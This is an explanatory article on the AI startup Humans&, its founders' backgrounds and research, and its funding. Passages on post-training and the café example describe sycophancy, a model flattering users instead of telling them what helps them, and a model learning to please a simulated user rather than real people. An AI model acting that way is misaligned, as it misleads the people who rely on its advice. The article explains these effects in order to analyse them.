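# The founders of Humans&amp; and why they left their AI labs

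## How Humans&amp; was founded and who its founders are

Humans&amp; is a California artificial intelligence company that started in autumn 2025. When it announced itself publicly on 20 January 2026, it had about 20 people, no product and $480 million from investors. It calls itself a "human-centric" AI lab, meaning that its models should help people work together instead of doing the work for them. Its five founders are Eric Zelikman, Andi Peng, Georges Harik, Yuchen He and Noah Goodman. Three of them came from frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the most capable level. Zelikman and He came from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Peng came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their moves drew attention partly because Peng tied hers to a disagreement with Anthropic about what AI is for.

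### From September 2025 to the launch

Zelikman left xAI in September 2025, and Particle's *Humans&amp; Lands $480 Million Seed at $4.48 Billion Valuation* dates the company's founding to the same month. SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026) called it three months old on 20 January, which suggests October. The dates could both be right, since people can leave a job, agree to start a company and register it on different days.

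Humans&amp; attracted outside money almost at once. Scale Venture Partners' portfolio page, *Humans&amp;*, dates the investment firm's first investment to October 2025. In *Announcing our investment in humans&amp;*, Siddharth Ramakrishnan (2026) recalled that the firm invested before the founders had found an office. Also in October 2025, the press reported that Zelikman was in talks to raise $1 billion at a valuation (the price investors put on the whole company) of $4 billion to $5 billion. Business Insider's *Eric Zelikman, a top AI researcher who departed xAI in September* gave the valuation as $4 billion. It compared Humans&amp; with Thinking Machines Lab, the company of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, which had raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation earlier that year.

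In January, Humans&amp; announced a smaller deal. It had raised $480 million at a valuation of $4.48 billion in a seed round, a company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. The investors got roughly a tenth of the company, whether or not the valuation includes the new money. They would have got a fifth or a quarter on the terms that Business Insider described. The founders therefore raised less than half the sum under discussion in October and kept a larger share of the company. It is unclear from these figures alone whether they preferred to raise less or couldn't raise the rest.

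In March 2026 the law firm Goodwin, which advised Humans& on the financing, put the round at over $500 million and the valuation at approximately $4.5 billion. The company's own figure for the round on the day of the launch was $480 million. Goodwin did not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that a few more investors joined after the announcement, as often happens, but this is a guess.

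SV Angel, veteran Silicon Valley investor Ron Conway's firm, led the round with Harik, so some of the money came from one of the founders. Chowdhry (2026), in *Humans&amp; Raises $480 Million Seed Funding At $4.48 Billion Valuation*, named the other main backers as the chipmaker Nvidia, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Alphabet's venture arm GV, Laurene Powell Jobs's Emerson Collective, and the venture firms Forerunner, S32, DCVC, Human Capital, Felicis and CRV. The funding tracker Startup Intros (2026) lists more individual investors, including Igor Babuschkin and Yuhuai Wu, two of xAI's co-founders. Their investments suggest that Zelikman and He still had friends among the people who built xAI, but don't show how xAI as a company reacted to losing them.

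The round comes to about $24 million for each person on the team. Most of it was never meant for salaries. According to Particle, Peng told Crunchbase News that the company expected to spend most of the capital on compute, the chips and data-centre time that training a model consumes. (Nvidia is therefore an investor in Humans&amp; and very probably a supplier to it as well.)

### How a model is made

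A language model starts out as a very large set of adjustable numbers that encode nothing useful. In **pre-training**, the first stage, engineers have it predict what comes next at every point in an enormous collection of text. Given "she put the kettle on the", the model assigns a probability to each possible continuation. If the real text continues with "stove" and the model gave "stove" a low probability, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make "stove" more likely next time. After trillions of such corrections, the model writes fluently and has learned a great many facts. It is still not much of an assistant, because it has only learned to continue text, and in text one question quite often follows another.

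**Post-training** is the later stages of training, which shape how the model answers and behaves. Developers typically train the model to imitate good answers, then have it write its own and adjust it towards those that people or another program judge better. Post-training largely determines whether a chatbot admits ignorance or asks what the user meant. It also affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them.

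Much of post-training now relies on **reinforcement learning**, in which a model tries outputs and the training program adjusts it towards those that score higher. For example, the model might write a dozen attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer. A program checks the final line of each, and the training makes the steps behind the correct attempts more likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution, which saves the cost of labelling data, as SiliconANGLE pointed out, but the method can still require many chips. Developers use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which are language models that learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

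On his website, *Eric Zelikman*, Zelikman describes himself as a key contributor to the pre-training data for Grok 2. He then started and scaled up reinforcement learning for Grok 3 Thinking, a reasoning model, and built the reinforcement learning system for agents (models that take actions over many steps, such as searching the web or running code) in Grok 4. Ramakrishnan instead credits him with leading post-training for Grok 2. He may have done both, but Zelikman's account of his own work is the better source, and Chowdhry's report of the launch matches it. Peng worked on reinforcement learning and post-training at Anthropic, at the stage where a company decides what its model should be good at.

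That decision depends on what earns a high score in training. Suppose a user asks for help planning a move abroad. If the training program scores each reply separately, a question like "do you have children of school age?" earns little credit because it doesn't help the user yet. If the program scores the whole conversation at the end, the same question may be the best reply, because it improves every later one. In remarks that Business Insider quoted, Zelikman complained that developers "treat every turn of a conversation as its own game", and that their models therefore fail to account for the long-term effects of their replies. The venture firm Felicis made the same criticism when explaining its investment, and said that Humans&amp; would put long-term reinforcement learning at the core of its models.

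Each attempt at a long task takes more time and so costs more, and when a single score arrives after forty exchanges, it is hard to work out which exchanges earned it. The method isn't unique to Humans&amp;. SiliconANGLE described long tasks as a major focus for machine learning researchers generally, with Google among those working on them. The same kind of training can produce a model that consults people throughout a project or one that works autonomously on long tasks, with little or no human input, so Humans&amp; and the frontier labs disagree mostly about what to reward.

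### The five founders

*Humans&amp;, a ‘human-centric’ AI startup founded by Anthropic, xAI, Google alums* (Bellan, 2026) gives the clearest account of who the founders are and where they came from. The table below lists the employers and roles reported in that article, along with Zelikman's own description of his work.

| Founder | Last major employer | Role there | Left a frontier lab in 2025? | Reason on record at the launch? |
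|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Zelikman | xAI | Pre-training data for Grok 2; reinforcement learning for Grok 3 and Grok 4 | Yes, in September | Yes, as criticism of how the field trains models |
| Andi Peng | Anthropic | Reinforcement learning and post-training, Claude 3.5 to 4.5 | Yes | Yes, about Anthropic itself |
| Yuchen He | xAI | Researcher on Grok | Yes | None |
| Georges Harik | Google | Seventh employee; helped build its first advertising systems | No | No lab departure to explain |
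| Noah Goodman | Stanford University | Professor of psychology and computer science | No departure reported | None |

Zelikman's departure is the only one with a month given in the launch coverage. The 2025 date for Peng's and He's departures is inferred from the company's age. Goodman has also worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, but nobody presented him at the launch as having just left it.

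The phrase "founded by people who left the big labs" fits only three of the five founders, and even for them it is incomplete. Goodman was one of Zelikman's two doctoral advisers at Stanford, and Goodman's research group there, CoCoLab, lists Zelikman among its graduate students. Harik and Zelikman wrote the 2024 paper *Quiet-STaR* together. Felicis's partner, who has known Harik for three decades, recalled thinking at the time that the group was "chasing something genuinely new". At least three of the founders were therefore connected through Stanford research rather than a shared employer, and those connections predate any quarrel with a frontier lab that the press reported in 2026. The company might well have been founded without such a quarrel.

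### Why the lists of founders disagree

Launch-day articles differ on which labs the founders of Humans& came from. Reuters' *AI startup Humans& raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* (2026) mentions former OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI researchers but omits Anthropic. Cade Metz's New York Times report, *An A.I. Start-Up Says It Wants to Empower Workers, Not Replace Them*, lists Anthropic, Google and xAI.

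The company's own announcement explains most of the difference. Chowdhry reports that Humans&amp; described itself as the creation of researchers from Google, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Meta and other labs and universities. This describes the whole founding team of about 20. Bellan, also relying on the company, names the five founders and then says that the employees also come from OpenAI, Meta, the AI start-up Reflection, the research institute AI2 and MIT. On this reading, the company's statement supports the Times's description of the founders. Reuters' version is correct only if it includes the wider team or counts jobs that a founder held before the most recent one, because none of the five came to Humans&amp; directly from OpenAI.

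Investors also differ on who founded Humans&amp;. Ramakrishnan calls it a lab "founded by Eric Zelikman and Georges Harik", while the portfolio page of his firm, Scale, lists all five founders. Scale invested very early, so he may be remembering the two people involved at the time, and he mentions a "broader founding team" later in the same piece. Forerunner's *humans&amp;* lists Zelikman, Goodman and Peng but omits Harik, who co-led the round in which Forerunner took part. That page seems to be incomplete rather than a conflicting account.

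Sources disagree about Goodman's role. The business site Founded names the other four as founders and has Goodman "as an advisor". Humans&amp; counts him as a co-founder, as do Bellan, Particle and both of the investors' lists just mentioned that name more than two people, so Founded is probably wrong. But the title doesn't show how much time he spends at the company, and a professor could be called a co-founder while doing roughly what an adviser does.

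### How much the founders' words can prove

A founder's quoted words are the best evidence of why that founder left. A reporter's paraphrase is weaker, because the emphasis, and sometimes the causal link, may be the reporter's. A motive that a writer or reader infers from the circumstances is the weakest evidence.

Speaking to the Times about Anthropic's pride in models that worked alone for many hours, Peng said, "That was never my motivation. I think of machines and humans as complementary." The opening of the Times article, which survives in TelecomLive's *An AI startup says it wants to empower workers, not replace them*, makes a stronger claim, that Peng came to realise that Anthropic, like many other AI companies, was trying to build technology that would "systematically replace people in the workforce". That claim is Metz's summary, though Peng may have said as much in the interview.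 Her quoted words show only that she and Anthropic wanted to build different things.

Frank Landymore infers why the founders left in *Grinning Wolf Tells Little Red Riding Hood*, a sardonic article for the news site Futurism. He calls them "cast-offs" of the big AI companies, which suggests they were forced out, and describes Zelikman as newly free from "the shackles of Musk leadership". He supports neither phrase with a quotation. Zelikman says in the article that question-and-answer chatbots won't get people working together. Landymore also mentions the thousands of non-consensual sexual images that Grok generated in January 2026, but these can't be why Zelikman left, since he had been gone for about four months.

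Even direct quotations from the founders are only weak evidence of why they left, because of their timing. Business Insider published Zelikman's criticisms while he was trying to raise $1 billion, and the Times interviews accompanied the announcement of the seed round. Investors have little reason to fund a new lab unless they think the established ones are getting something important wrong, so "the big labs are on the wrong path" is both an explanation for leaving and a sales pitch. That doesn't make it insincere, since people who believe it are presumably more likely to leave. But founders in this position would probably say something similar whether or not they believed it. Work they did before they needed investors is better evidence, and so are their later choices, including what Humans&amp; went on to release and Peng's own departure from it in July 2026.

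Much of the coverage repeats the same material, so it adds little evidence. Chowdhry's article, Bellan's article and Scale's website all repeat Humans&amp;'s description of its purpose as making AI a "connective tissue" between people, perhaps because they drew on the same company text. Landymore's quotations come from the Times, and TelecomLive's *AI startup Humans&amp; raises $480 million at $4.5 billion valuation* repeats the Reuters story. There are only a few interviews, and most of what they contain about motives comes from Peng and Zelikman. Yuchen He may have shared Zelikman's reasons, since he left the same lab for the same start-up, but nothing he said at the launch confirms it.

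## Eric Zelikman: research on reasoning, work at xAI and departure

Eric Zelikman became known for training language models to answer questions correctly. Since leaving xAI, he has criticised the field for training them to do little else. He did most of his research before he had investors to persuade, so it is useful for checking the reasons he now gives for leaving.

According to Zelikman's website, he finished a Stanford degree in symbolic systems in 2020, worked for a year at the investment bank Lazard, and began a doctorate in computer science at Stanford in September 2021. He went on leave in March 2024 to join xAI. The TED AI conference's speaker page lists his doctorate as finished, but his own site has three question marks in place of an end date.

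### STaR

By early 2022, researchers knew that language models do better on hard questions if they first write out their reasoning, called a rationale or chain of thought. It was hard to get them to do this well. Having people write thousands of rationales for a model to imitate was expensive. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt usually gave worse answers than training the model on a large set of questions and answers.

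Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had the model produce its own training examples instead. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman and Yuhuai Wu, who was at Stanford and Google Research, contributed equally. The other authors were Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman, one of Zelikman's doctoral advisers. They started with a pre-trained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples, and then ran a loop:

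1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and keeps only the rationales that led to a correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. If the new rationale reaches the correct answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
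4. The researchers train the original model on everything the program kept, then return to step 1 with the newly trained model.

CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, includes a question about where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market. Suppose the model first writes that the answer is fruit basket because grapes are fruit and people keep fruit in a fruit basket. (This failed attempt is invented, but the rest follows an example in the paper.) The program discards this rationale because the correct answer is grocery cart.

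It then shows the model the question again with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The model writes that the answer should be where groceries go before checking out, and that a grocery cart makes the most sense. The program removes the mark and saves the question, rationale and answer as if the model had needed no help. After training on thousands of such examples, the model is more likely to start by working out what the question requires. In the next round it may get the grapes question right without a hint.

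Without hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it fails, and it would stop improving once it could solve no new ones.

Keeping only the successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the training follows approximately this gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's numbers:

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p_M(\hat{y}_i, \hat{r}_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

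Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ is its known answer, and $\hat{r}_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the rationale and answer that the model $M$ writes. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't, so failed attempts have no effect. A successful attempt makes the same rationale more probable next time, regardless of the rationale's quality.

The researchers used GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion parameters. They tested it on CommonsenseQA and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths word problems.

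| How GPT-J learned the task | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, with rationales | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Training on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly matched a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone. Hints improved results on CommonsenseQA but made little difference on GSM8K. They also sped up learning to add, with accuracy on two-digit sums rising from under 1% to 32% after one round.

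STaR's main weakness is that it keeps rationales that reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. On a test with five options, guessing gives the correct answer about 20% of the time. One question asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel runs up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded, correctly, that the answer was a tree.

Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more varied attempts to collect more correct answers, but this produced more answers that were correct despite faulty reasoning. In arithmetic, the model's written steps eventually became meaningless. STaR did improve the reasoning on average, judging by crowdworkers, who were 30% more likely to rank its rationales above those from the untrained model. But the researchers left open the problem of how to filter out bad reasoning, especially for yes-or-no questions,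 where half of all guesses are correct. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, identifies a related problem, which is that training for accuracy alone often leaves a model's confidence a poor guide to whether it is right.

### Quiet-STaR

STaR needs questions with known answers, and most text doesn't come in that form. *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman et al., 2024) extended the idea to ordinary web pages. Zelikman wrote the paper with his Stanford colleagues Yijia Shao, Nick Haber and Noah Goodman, and with Georges Harik and Varuna Jayasiri of a company called Notbad AI. Zelikman, Harik and Goodman later co-founded Humans&, and Jayasiri became a founding employee.

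In Quiet-STaR, the model writes a short hidden thought after every token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. It then predicts the text that follows. Early in training the thoughts are mostly useless, so a small extra network decides how much weight to give the prediction made with the thought and how much to give the one made without it. The model writes several thoughts at each point, and the training program rewards those that predict the real text better than average:

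$$r = \log p(\text{next tokens} \mid \text{thought}) - \log \bar{p}(\text{next tokens})$$

The first term uses the probability that the model gives the real next few tokens after a particular thought, and the second uses the average across all the thoughts at that point. If a thought raises the probability to 0.2 when the average is 0.1, the reward is log 2, or about 0.7. One example in the paper is a passage on how to make magnesium nitride. A hidden thought about the reaction that forms it helped the model predict that the next step was to heat the metal.

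The researchers trained Mistral 7B, a public model with 7 billion parameters, on web pages with a lot of mathematics. They then tested it zero-shot, meaning without worked examples or training on the tests' questions. Its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. Training on more general web text gave smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. The thoughts helped mostly with difficult tokens and did little for the average one.

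Hidden thoughts also required a lot of computation, because the model had to generate many tokens for every token of output. Writing the reasoning out openly worked much better than hidden thoughts alone. On a sample of 128 GSM8K questions, the original Mistral model scored 40.6% by majority vote over eight step-by-step answers, and adding Quiet-STaR's hidden thoughts raised this to 47.7%.

### How reasoning models developed afterwards

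Both papers, with scores of around 10% on GSM8K, are now only of historical interest. The reasoning models that followed mostly wrote one long chain of thought before answering, as in STaR, instead of a short thought at every token. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, said in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the main advance from o1-preview to o3 was letting the model use tools during its chain of thought.

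Other researchers worked on the weaknesses of the two methods. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several descendants of STaR, including V-STaR, which trains a separate model to check solutions, using both correct and incorrect examples. Another descendant, STaR-GATE, rewards a model for asking useful questions, which is close to what Humans& says it wants. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) applies STaR's loop to strategies for reasoning, and *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) gradually trains a model to work without the hidden thoughts, which removes the extra computation they require.

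Ramakrishnan, whose firm invested in Humans&, wrote that Zelikman "pioneered reasoning models" before any major company released one. The dates support him, since STaR preceded o1-preview by two and a half years. But OpenAI didn't publish its training recipe for o1, so it is unclear how much STaR influenced it. STaR also had predecessors. It credits an earlier method, Expert Iteration, as an inspiration, and cites work by OpenAI researchers who had trained a model to prove theorems in a similar loop. Zelikman's website makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend, that nobody had published a paper before STaR in which a language model learned to reason in ordinary language from rationales it had written itself.

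### Simulated students

One of Zelikman's earlier papers, *Generating and Evaluating Tests for K-12 Students with Language Model Simulations* (Zelikman, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is closer to the idea behind Humans&. It concerns a reading test in which pupils have three minutes to mark simple sentences, such as "Sweaters can be made of coal," as true or false. Adding new sentences is expensive because hundreds of pupils normally have to try them first. Zelikman and his colleagues trained a language model to stand in for the pupils.

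The researchers used 183,782 responses from 1,962 people. They trained the model to use some of a person's earlier responses to predict that person's answer to another sentence and how long it would take. OpenAI's GPT-4 then wrote new sentences, and the researchers used the model to estimate how past participants would have responded to them. On sentences kept out of training, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect match. For response times, it was 0.50.

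The researchers then gave a new test to 234 pupils, whose scores correlated at 0.93 with their scores on a test written by experts. This result can't be attributed to the simulator alone, because the researchers had also removed ambiguous sentences by hand. A smaller trial with adults, without this hand filtering, is better evidence that the simulator works. The correlation was 0.92 for sentences that passed the simulator's check and 0.75 for those it had flagged as ambiguous.

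Ramakrishnan wrote that Zelikman's early work on simulating users "directly informs" how Humans& trains models for long conversations. The connection makes sense because a model needs a great many conversations to learn from, and simulated users are much cheaper than real ones. But predicting whether a child will mark a sentence as true is far easier than predicting whether an adult will later regret taking advice. A model trained against simulated users could also learn responses that score well with the simulator but wouldn't work on people.

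### What he did at xAI

STaR appeared in March 2022, two years before Zelikman joined xAI and about a year before Musk founded the company. Some press coverage wrongly places the paper in his time at xAI. Quiet-STaR appeared in March 2024, the month he joined, but he published it as a Stanford researcher.

At xAI he worked on three generations of Grok. Paster's website, *Keiran Paster*, gives a colleague's account of work on the same models. (Paster was also lead author of OpenWebMath, the collection of mathematical web pages used for Quiet-STaR.)

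| Model | Zelikman's account of his own work | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | Key contributor to the pre-training data | Ramakrishnan credits him with leading post-training; Paster reports filtering and mixing the web data |
| Grok 3 | Started and scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning | Chowdhry has him overseeing the scaling; Paster was an early member of the reasoning team and worked on its training and data recipes |
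| Grok 4 | Built the reinforcement learning system and recipe for agents | Ramakrishnan credits him with the recipe, working with small teams; Paster led work on reinforcement learning data |

Zelikman describes his work on Grok 2 more modestly than his investor does, which is another reason to prefer his account. Paster's account doesn't contradict either, but it suggests that words like "built" and "started" mean he did a large share of a team's work. Zelikman also says he led several experimental projects that xAI hadn't yet released.

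According to the encyclopedia article *Grok (chatbot)*, xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and Musk said it had used ten times as much computing power as Grok 2. Zelikman left seven months after this prominent release, which was built partly on his speciality. Nothing in this record suggests that xAI had sidelined his research.

### His stated reasons

Zelikman's quoted remarks explain why he started Humans& better than why he left xAI. In them he criticises the whole field and never singles out xAI. In January 2026 he told the New York Times that AI could help people do more together, but added, in a remark that Landymore quotes, "The current paradigm — questioning and answering — is not going to get us there."

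He was more specific in TechCrunch's *Humans& thinks coordination is the next frontier for AI*, published the same week. In the reporter's paraphrase, he said that chatbots ask questions constantly without understanding their value. He blamed this on developers optimising for how much a user immediately likes a reply and how likely the model is to answer correctly. STaR also rewards correct answers, so he is partly criticising an approach that he helped to develop.

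In *Humans&*, a No Priors podcast episode from 9 October 2025, Zelikman said he came to AI because he thought so much human talent was going to waste. According to an online summary of the episode, he first expected automation to free people to pursue what they cared about, then realised how hard it was for a model to understand what people wanted. The summary appears to be automatically generated, since it misspells his name and calls the company "Human's End", so it is a better guide to his topics than to his wording. In a similar remark quoted by Business Insider, he said he had always been a little disappointed that "so much of that talent doesn't get used".

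This account fits his earlier work. STaR, Quiet-STaR and his work on Grok mostly aimed to make models better at reasoning, without involving a person. The student simulator is a partial exception, though its purpose was to make tests cheaper. TED AI's 2025 speaker page, which still lists him at xAI, describes his aim as building models that learn from limited experience and reason with "human-like flexibility". It doesn't mention collaboration or any reason for leaving. His published research and this description give little sign that he held the Humans& view before 2025, but he may have changed his mind, and his years of work on this kind of training would have put him in a good position to notice its limits.

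### One reply or ten

Zelikman complains that developers treat each turn of a conversation as a separate game. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot that she plans to leave her job and open a café with her savings, and ask for its opinion. One reply might congratulate her and offer a checklist for choosing premises, while another might ask what the rent would be and how many months her savings would last. She would probably rate the first reply higher.

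If she gets the congratulations, she might spend the next eight turns planning the lease, the menu and the logo, then work out at the tenth that her money would run out in four months. Most of that planning is wasted. If she gets the awkward question, she discovers this at the second turn, and by the tenth she has a plan for a weekend market stall she can afford.

A training program that scores each reply separately will favour the congratulations, which is one way sycophancy arises. Adding up her ratings over ten turns might not fix this, because she could enjoy nine of them before finding the problem. The program would have to score how well the plan turned out for her, and she may not know that for months. In the No Priors summary, Zelikman compares collecting data on long-term interactions to studying slowly progressing diseases.

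Ramakrishnan's claim that the big labs optimise for "single-turn task completion" was at best incomplete by January 2026, because they were already training models on long tasks. Zelikman did so at xAI, where he built the training system for Grok 4's agents. A lab that can train a model from a single score at the end of a long coding task already has much of what it needs to train one from a single score after ten turns of conversation. TechCrunch also noted that the labs were working on collaboration: Anthropic had Claude Cowork, Google had put Gemini into its Workspace office software, and OpenAI was promoting systems in which several agents work together.

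This objection is strong, but it doesn't refute the café example. In a coding task, the model usually works with a computer, and tests can show whether the program runs. A model can become very good at such tasks without learning when to interrupt someone or how to tell them something unwelcome. TechCrunch's reporter thought none of the major companies seemed ready to rebuild a model around social skills. So Zelikman's argument that long-task training has concentrated on the wrong outcomes is reasonable, though his claim that the labs only train for single replies is weak. Even if he is right about the outcomes, a big lab could adopt better ones without redesigning everything else.

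### Did Grok's controversies drive him out?

Landymore's article mentioned Zelikman's exit alongside Grok's scandals, and the timing of one scandal is consistent with a link. In July 2025, about two months before he left, Grok produced antisemitic posts. The programmer Simon Willison reported on his blog that xAI blamed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot. The prompt described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". By xAI's account, then, the cause was separate from the training that Zelikman worked on. He could still have objected to the posts, but he doesn't mention Grok's behaviour in any of his quoted remarks.

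Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's co-founders, looks like a better candidate for this explanation. The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* notes that he left in August 2025, after several controversies over Grok, and started an AI safety fund. But in the farewell post quoted on Slashdot, he compared himself to "a proud parent" and thanked Musk for teaching him two "priceless lessons". The post doesn't support the idea that he left in protest, though he may have had private objections.

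Many others left xAI too. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) called the scale of the departures unusual and the exact reasons unclear. One co-founder, Greg Yang, left because of his health. Fortune also mentioned xAI's merger with SpaceX, but that came months after Zelikman left. Since so many people left for different reasons, his leaving soon after a scandal is weak evidence that the scandal was the cause. He also had a company to start with one of his co-authors.

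Startup Intros lists Babuschkin and Yuhuai Wu, another xAI co-founder, as individual investors in the seed round. Their investments are plausible but unconfirmed, so they are at most a tentative clue to how Zelikman left. The site correctly lists Jeff Bezos and Harik, but it gives Humans& a total of $960 million from two rounds, exactly double the announced $480 million, so it has probably counted the same round twice. The launch announcement reported by Chowdhry mentions other investors without naming Babuschkin or Wu.

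If Wu and Babuschkin did invest, their reasons may have had little to do with xAI. Wu was Zelikman's equal co-author on STaR, and Quiet-STaR thanks him for useful discussions. Babuschkin co-wrote the theorem-proving paper that STaR cited. Both knew this area of research well enough to judge Zelikman's work for themselves.

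## Andi Peng's research before and at Anthropic

Before she joined Anthropic, Andi Peng studied how people respond to advice from machines and how robots can learn what their owners want. Most of her papers on these subjects predate Humans& by at least a year, so she had no company to promote when she wrote them. They mostly fit her later remark that people and machines are complementary, though one contains some evidence against it.

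Peng wrote her first papers at Microsoft Research, where she was an AI resident. According to her website, she started a doctorate at MIT in September 2020 and an internship at FAIR, Facebook's AI research lab, in May 2021. In February 2023 she received her master's degree and won a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research among other causes.

### Hiring with a model's advice

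To hire more fairly, some employers insist on shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. In *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng, Nushi and colleagues tested whether this works. They showed more than 4,900 people eight invented candidates each and asked them to rank the best four. A program assigned male or female names to the profiles at random, so qualifications couldn't explain a consistent preference for one gender. Balanced lists corrected the bias in some professions, but no mix of men and women fully corrected it for nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists.

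Peng's next hiring study added a model's recommendations. Peng, Nushi and colleagues ran the experiment in 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*. They collected 397,907 online biographies, removed the names and the sentence giving the occupation, and trained two models to predict the occupation from the rest. One was a "bag of words" model, which adds up a weight for each word. The other was a small neural network, whose predictions are harder to explain.

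Participants saw eight biographies, for example of four teachers and four professors, and had to pick the four teachers. Some worked alone. Others saw recommendations from one of the models or from a random process, always in the same layout. The researchers collected 38,400 judgements. In the table, accuracy is the share of the right candidates that participants picked, averaged over the six occupations. Guessing would give 50%. The last column lists the statistically significant differences between accuracy for women and for men.

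| Who picked | Accuracy | Significant gender gaps, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.5% | Paralegals (9) and teachers (10), favouring women |
| People with random advice | 56.5% | Surgeons (13), favouring men |
| People with the neural network | 65.7% | None |
| People with the bag of words | 71.5% | Paralegals (15), favouring women; surgeons (16), favouring men |
| Neural network alone | 85.2% | Paralegals (11) and physicians (9), favouring women; surgeons (7), favouring men |
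| Bag of words alone | 82.8% | Paralegals (23), favouring women; surgeons (16), favouring men |

Both models made people more accurate, but people with a model's help did much worse than the model alone. On these numbers, an employer who cared only about accuracy should have removed the person. This evidence is awkward but not decisive, because guessing an occupation has a known right answer and the models had trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Real hiring depends heavily on what the employer wants, which a model can't learn from a biography.

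The results on gender are harder to explain. People who worked with the neural network showed no significant gaps, while working with the bag-of-words model seems to have given people a bias about surgeons that they didn't have alone. The paper's text describes the neural network as unbiased, but the paper's table marks significant gaps for it in three occupations, so the lack of significant gaps among people who worked with it can't be explained by their copying an unbiased model.

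Participants also followed the bag-of-words model more often when it was wrong, accepting 70% to 81% of its mistakes, depending on the occupation, compared with 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues suggested that people trust the simpler model more because they find it easier to understand. But participants saw only the recommendations, with no explanation of how either model worked, so it is unclear how they could have told the two apart. The researchers also wondered whether opaque advice makes people reflect more on their own biases. The 13-point gap for surgeons under random advice is evidence against this, since random advice is completely opaque.

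Still, the study gives good reason to test a model together with the people who will use it, since the two models were about equally accurate on their own but had quite different effects on people.

### A robot that can't pick up a glass mug

At MIT, Peng worked on how people give instructions to machines. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu et al., 2023) opens with a household robot that learned to fetch mugs in a factory where every mug was ceramic or metal. The robot crashes when its new owner asks for a glass one.

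The owner doesn't care what the mug is made of. The robot's movements depend on the material anyway, because nothing in its training showed that glass mugs should be handled like the others. The owner can't easily work this out by watching, since the coffee table or the position of the mug could equally be to blame. The method finds the cause and corrects it in four steps:

1. The owner demonstrates the task once, by fetching the glass mug.
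2. A program edits the image of the scene, for example by changing the mug's colour or removing another object, and computes what the robot would do in each version. When the program changes glass to ceramic, the robot's movements match the owner's.
3. The program shows the owner the failed attempt next to the successful one and asks whether the material should matter.
4. The owner says no. The program copies the demonstration many times, with the mug in a different material each time and the movements unchanged, and retrains the robot on the copies.

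The robot has now seen the same movements work for every material, so the material no longer predicts which movements to make. Another owner might answer yes in step 3 because they wanted a mug and consider a glass vessel a cup. The program would then make no copies. The robot's failure looks the same in both cases, and only the owner knows which correction is right.

In step 2, the program looks for the smallest edit that makes the robot behave as the owner did:

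$$\min_{\phi'} \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{1}[\phi'_{ij} \neq \phi_{ij}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a'_t - a^h_t| < \epsilon \ \text{ for every } t$$

Here $\phi_{ij}$ is property $j$ of object $i$ in the real scene, and $\phi'_{ij}$ is the same property after editing. The robot's action at moment $t$ in the edited scene is $a'_t$, the owner's is $a^h_t$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed. For the glass mug, one change is enough, so the sum is 1. Looking for the smallest edit keeps the program from attributing the failure to the table, the lighting and the mug all at once.

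The attraction is that the owner does very little work. "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs," Peng said in MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot*.

The researchers tested the method in three simulations: moving to a coloured goal, using a key to get through a door, and placing objects with a robot arm. In a pilot, five people tried to identify the cause of a failure without seeing any edited scenes, and none did better than chance. In the main study, 20 people gave 240 responses across 12 tasks. Seeing a successful attempt in an edited scene made them significantly more accurate in all three simulations. The improvement was largest for the robot arm, where objects came in 29 shapes and 81 colours and textures. More accurate answers also led to better robot performance after retraining.

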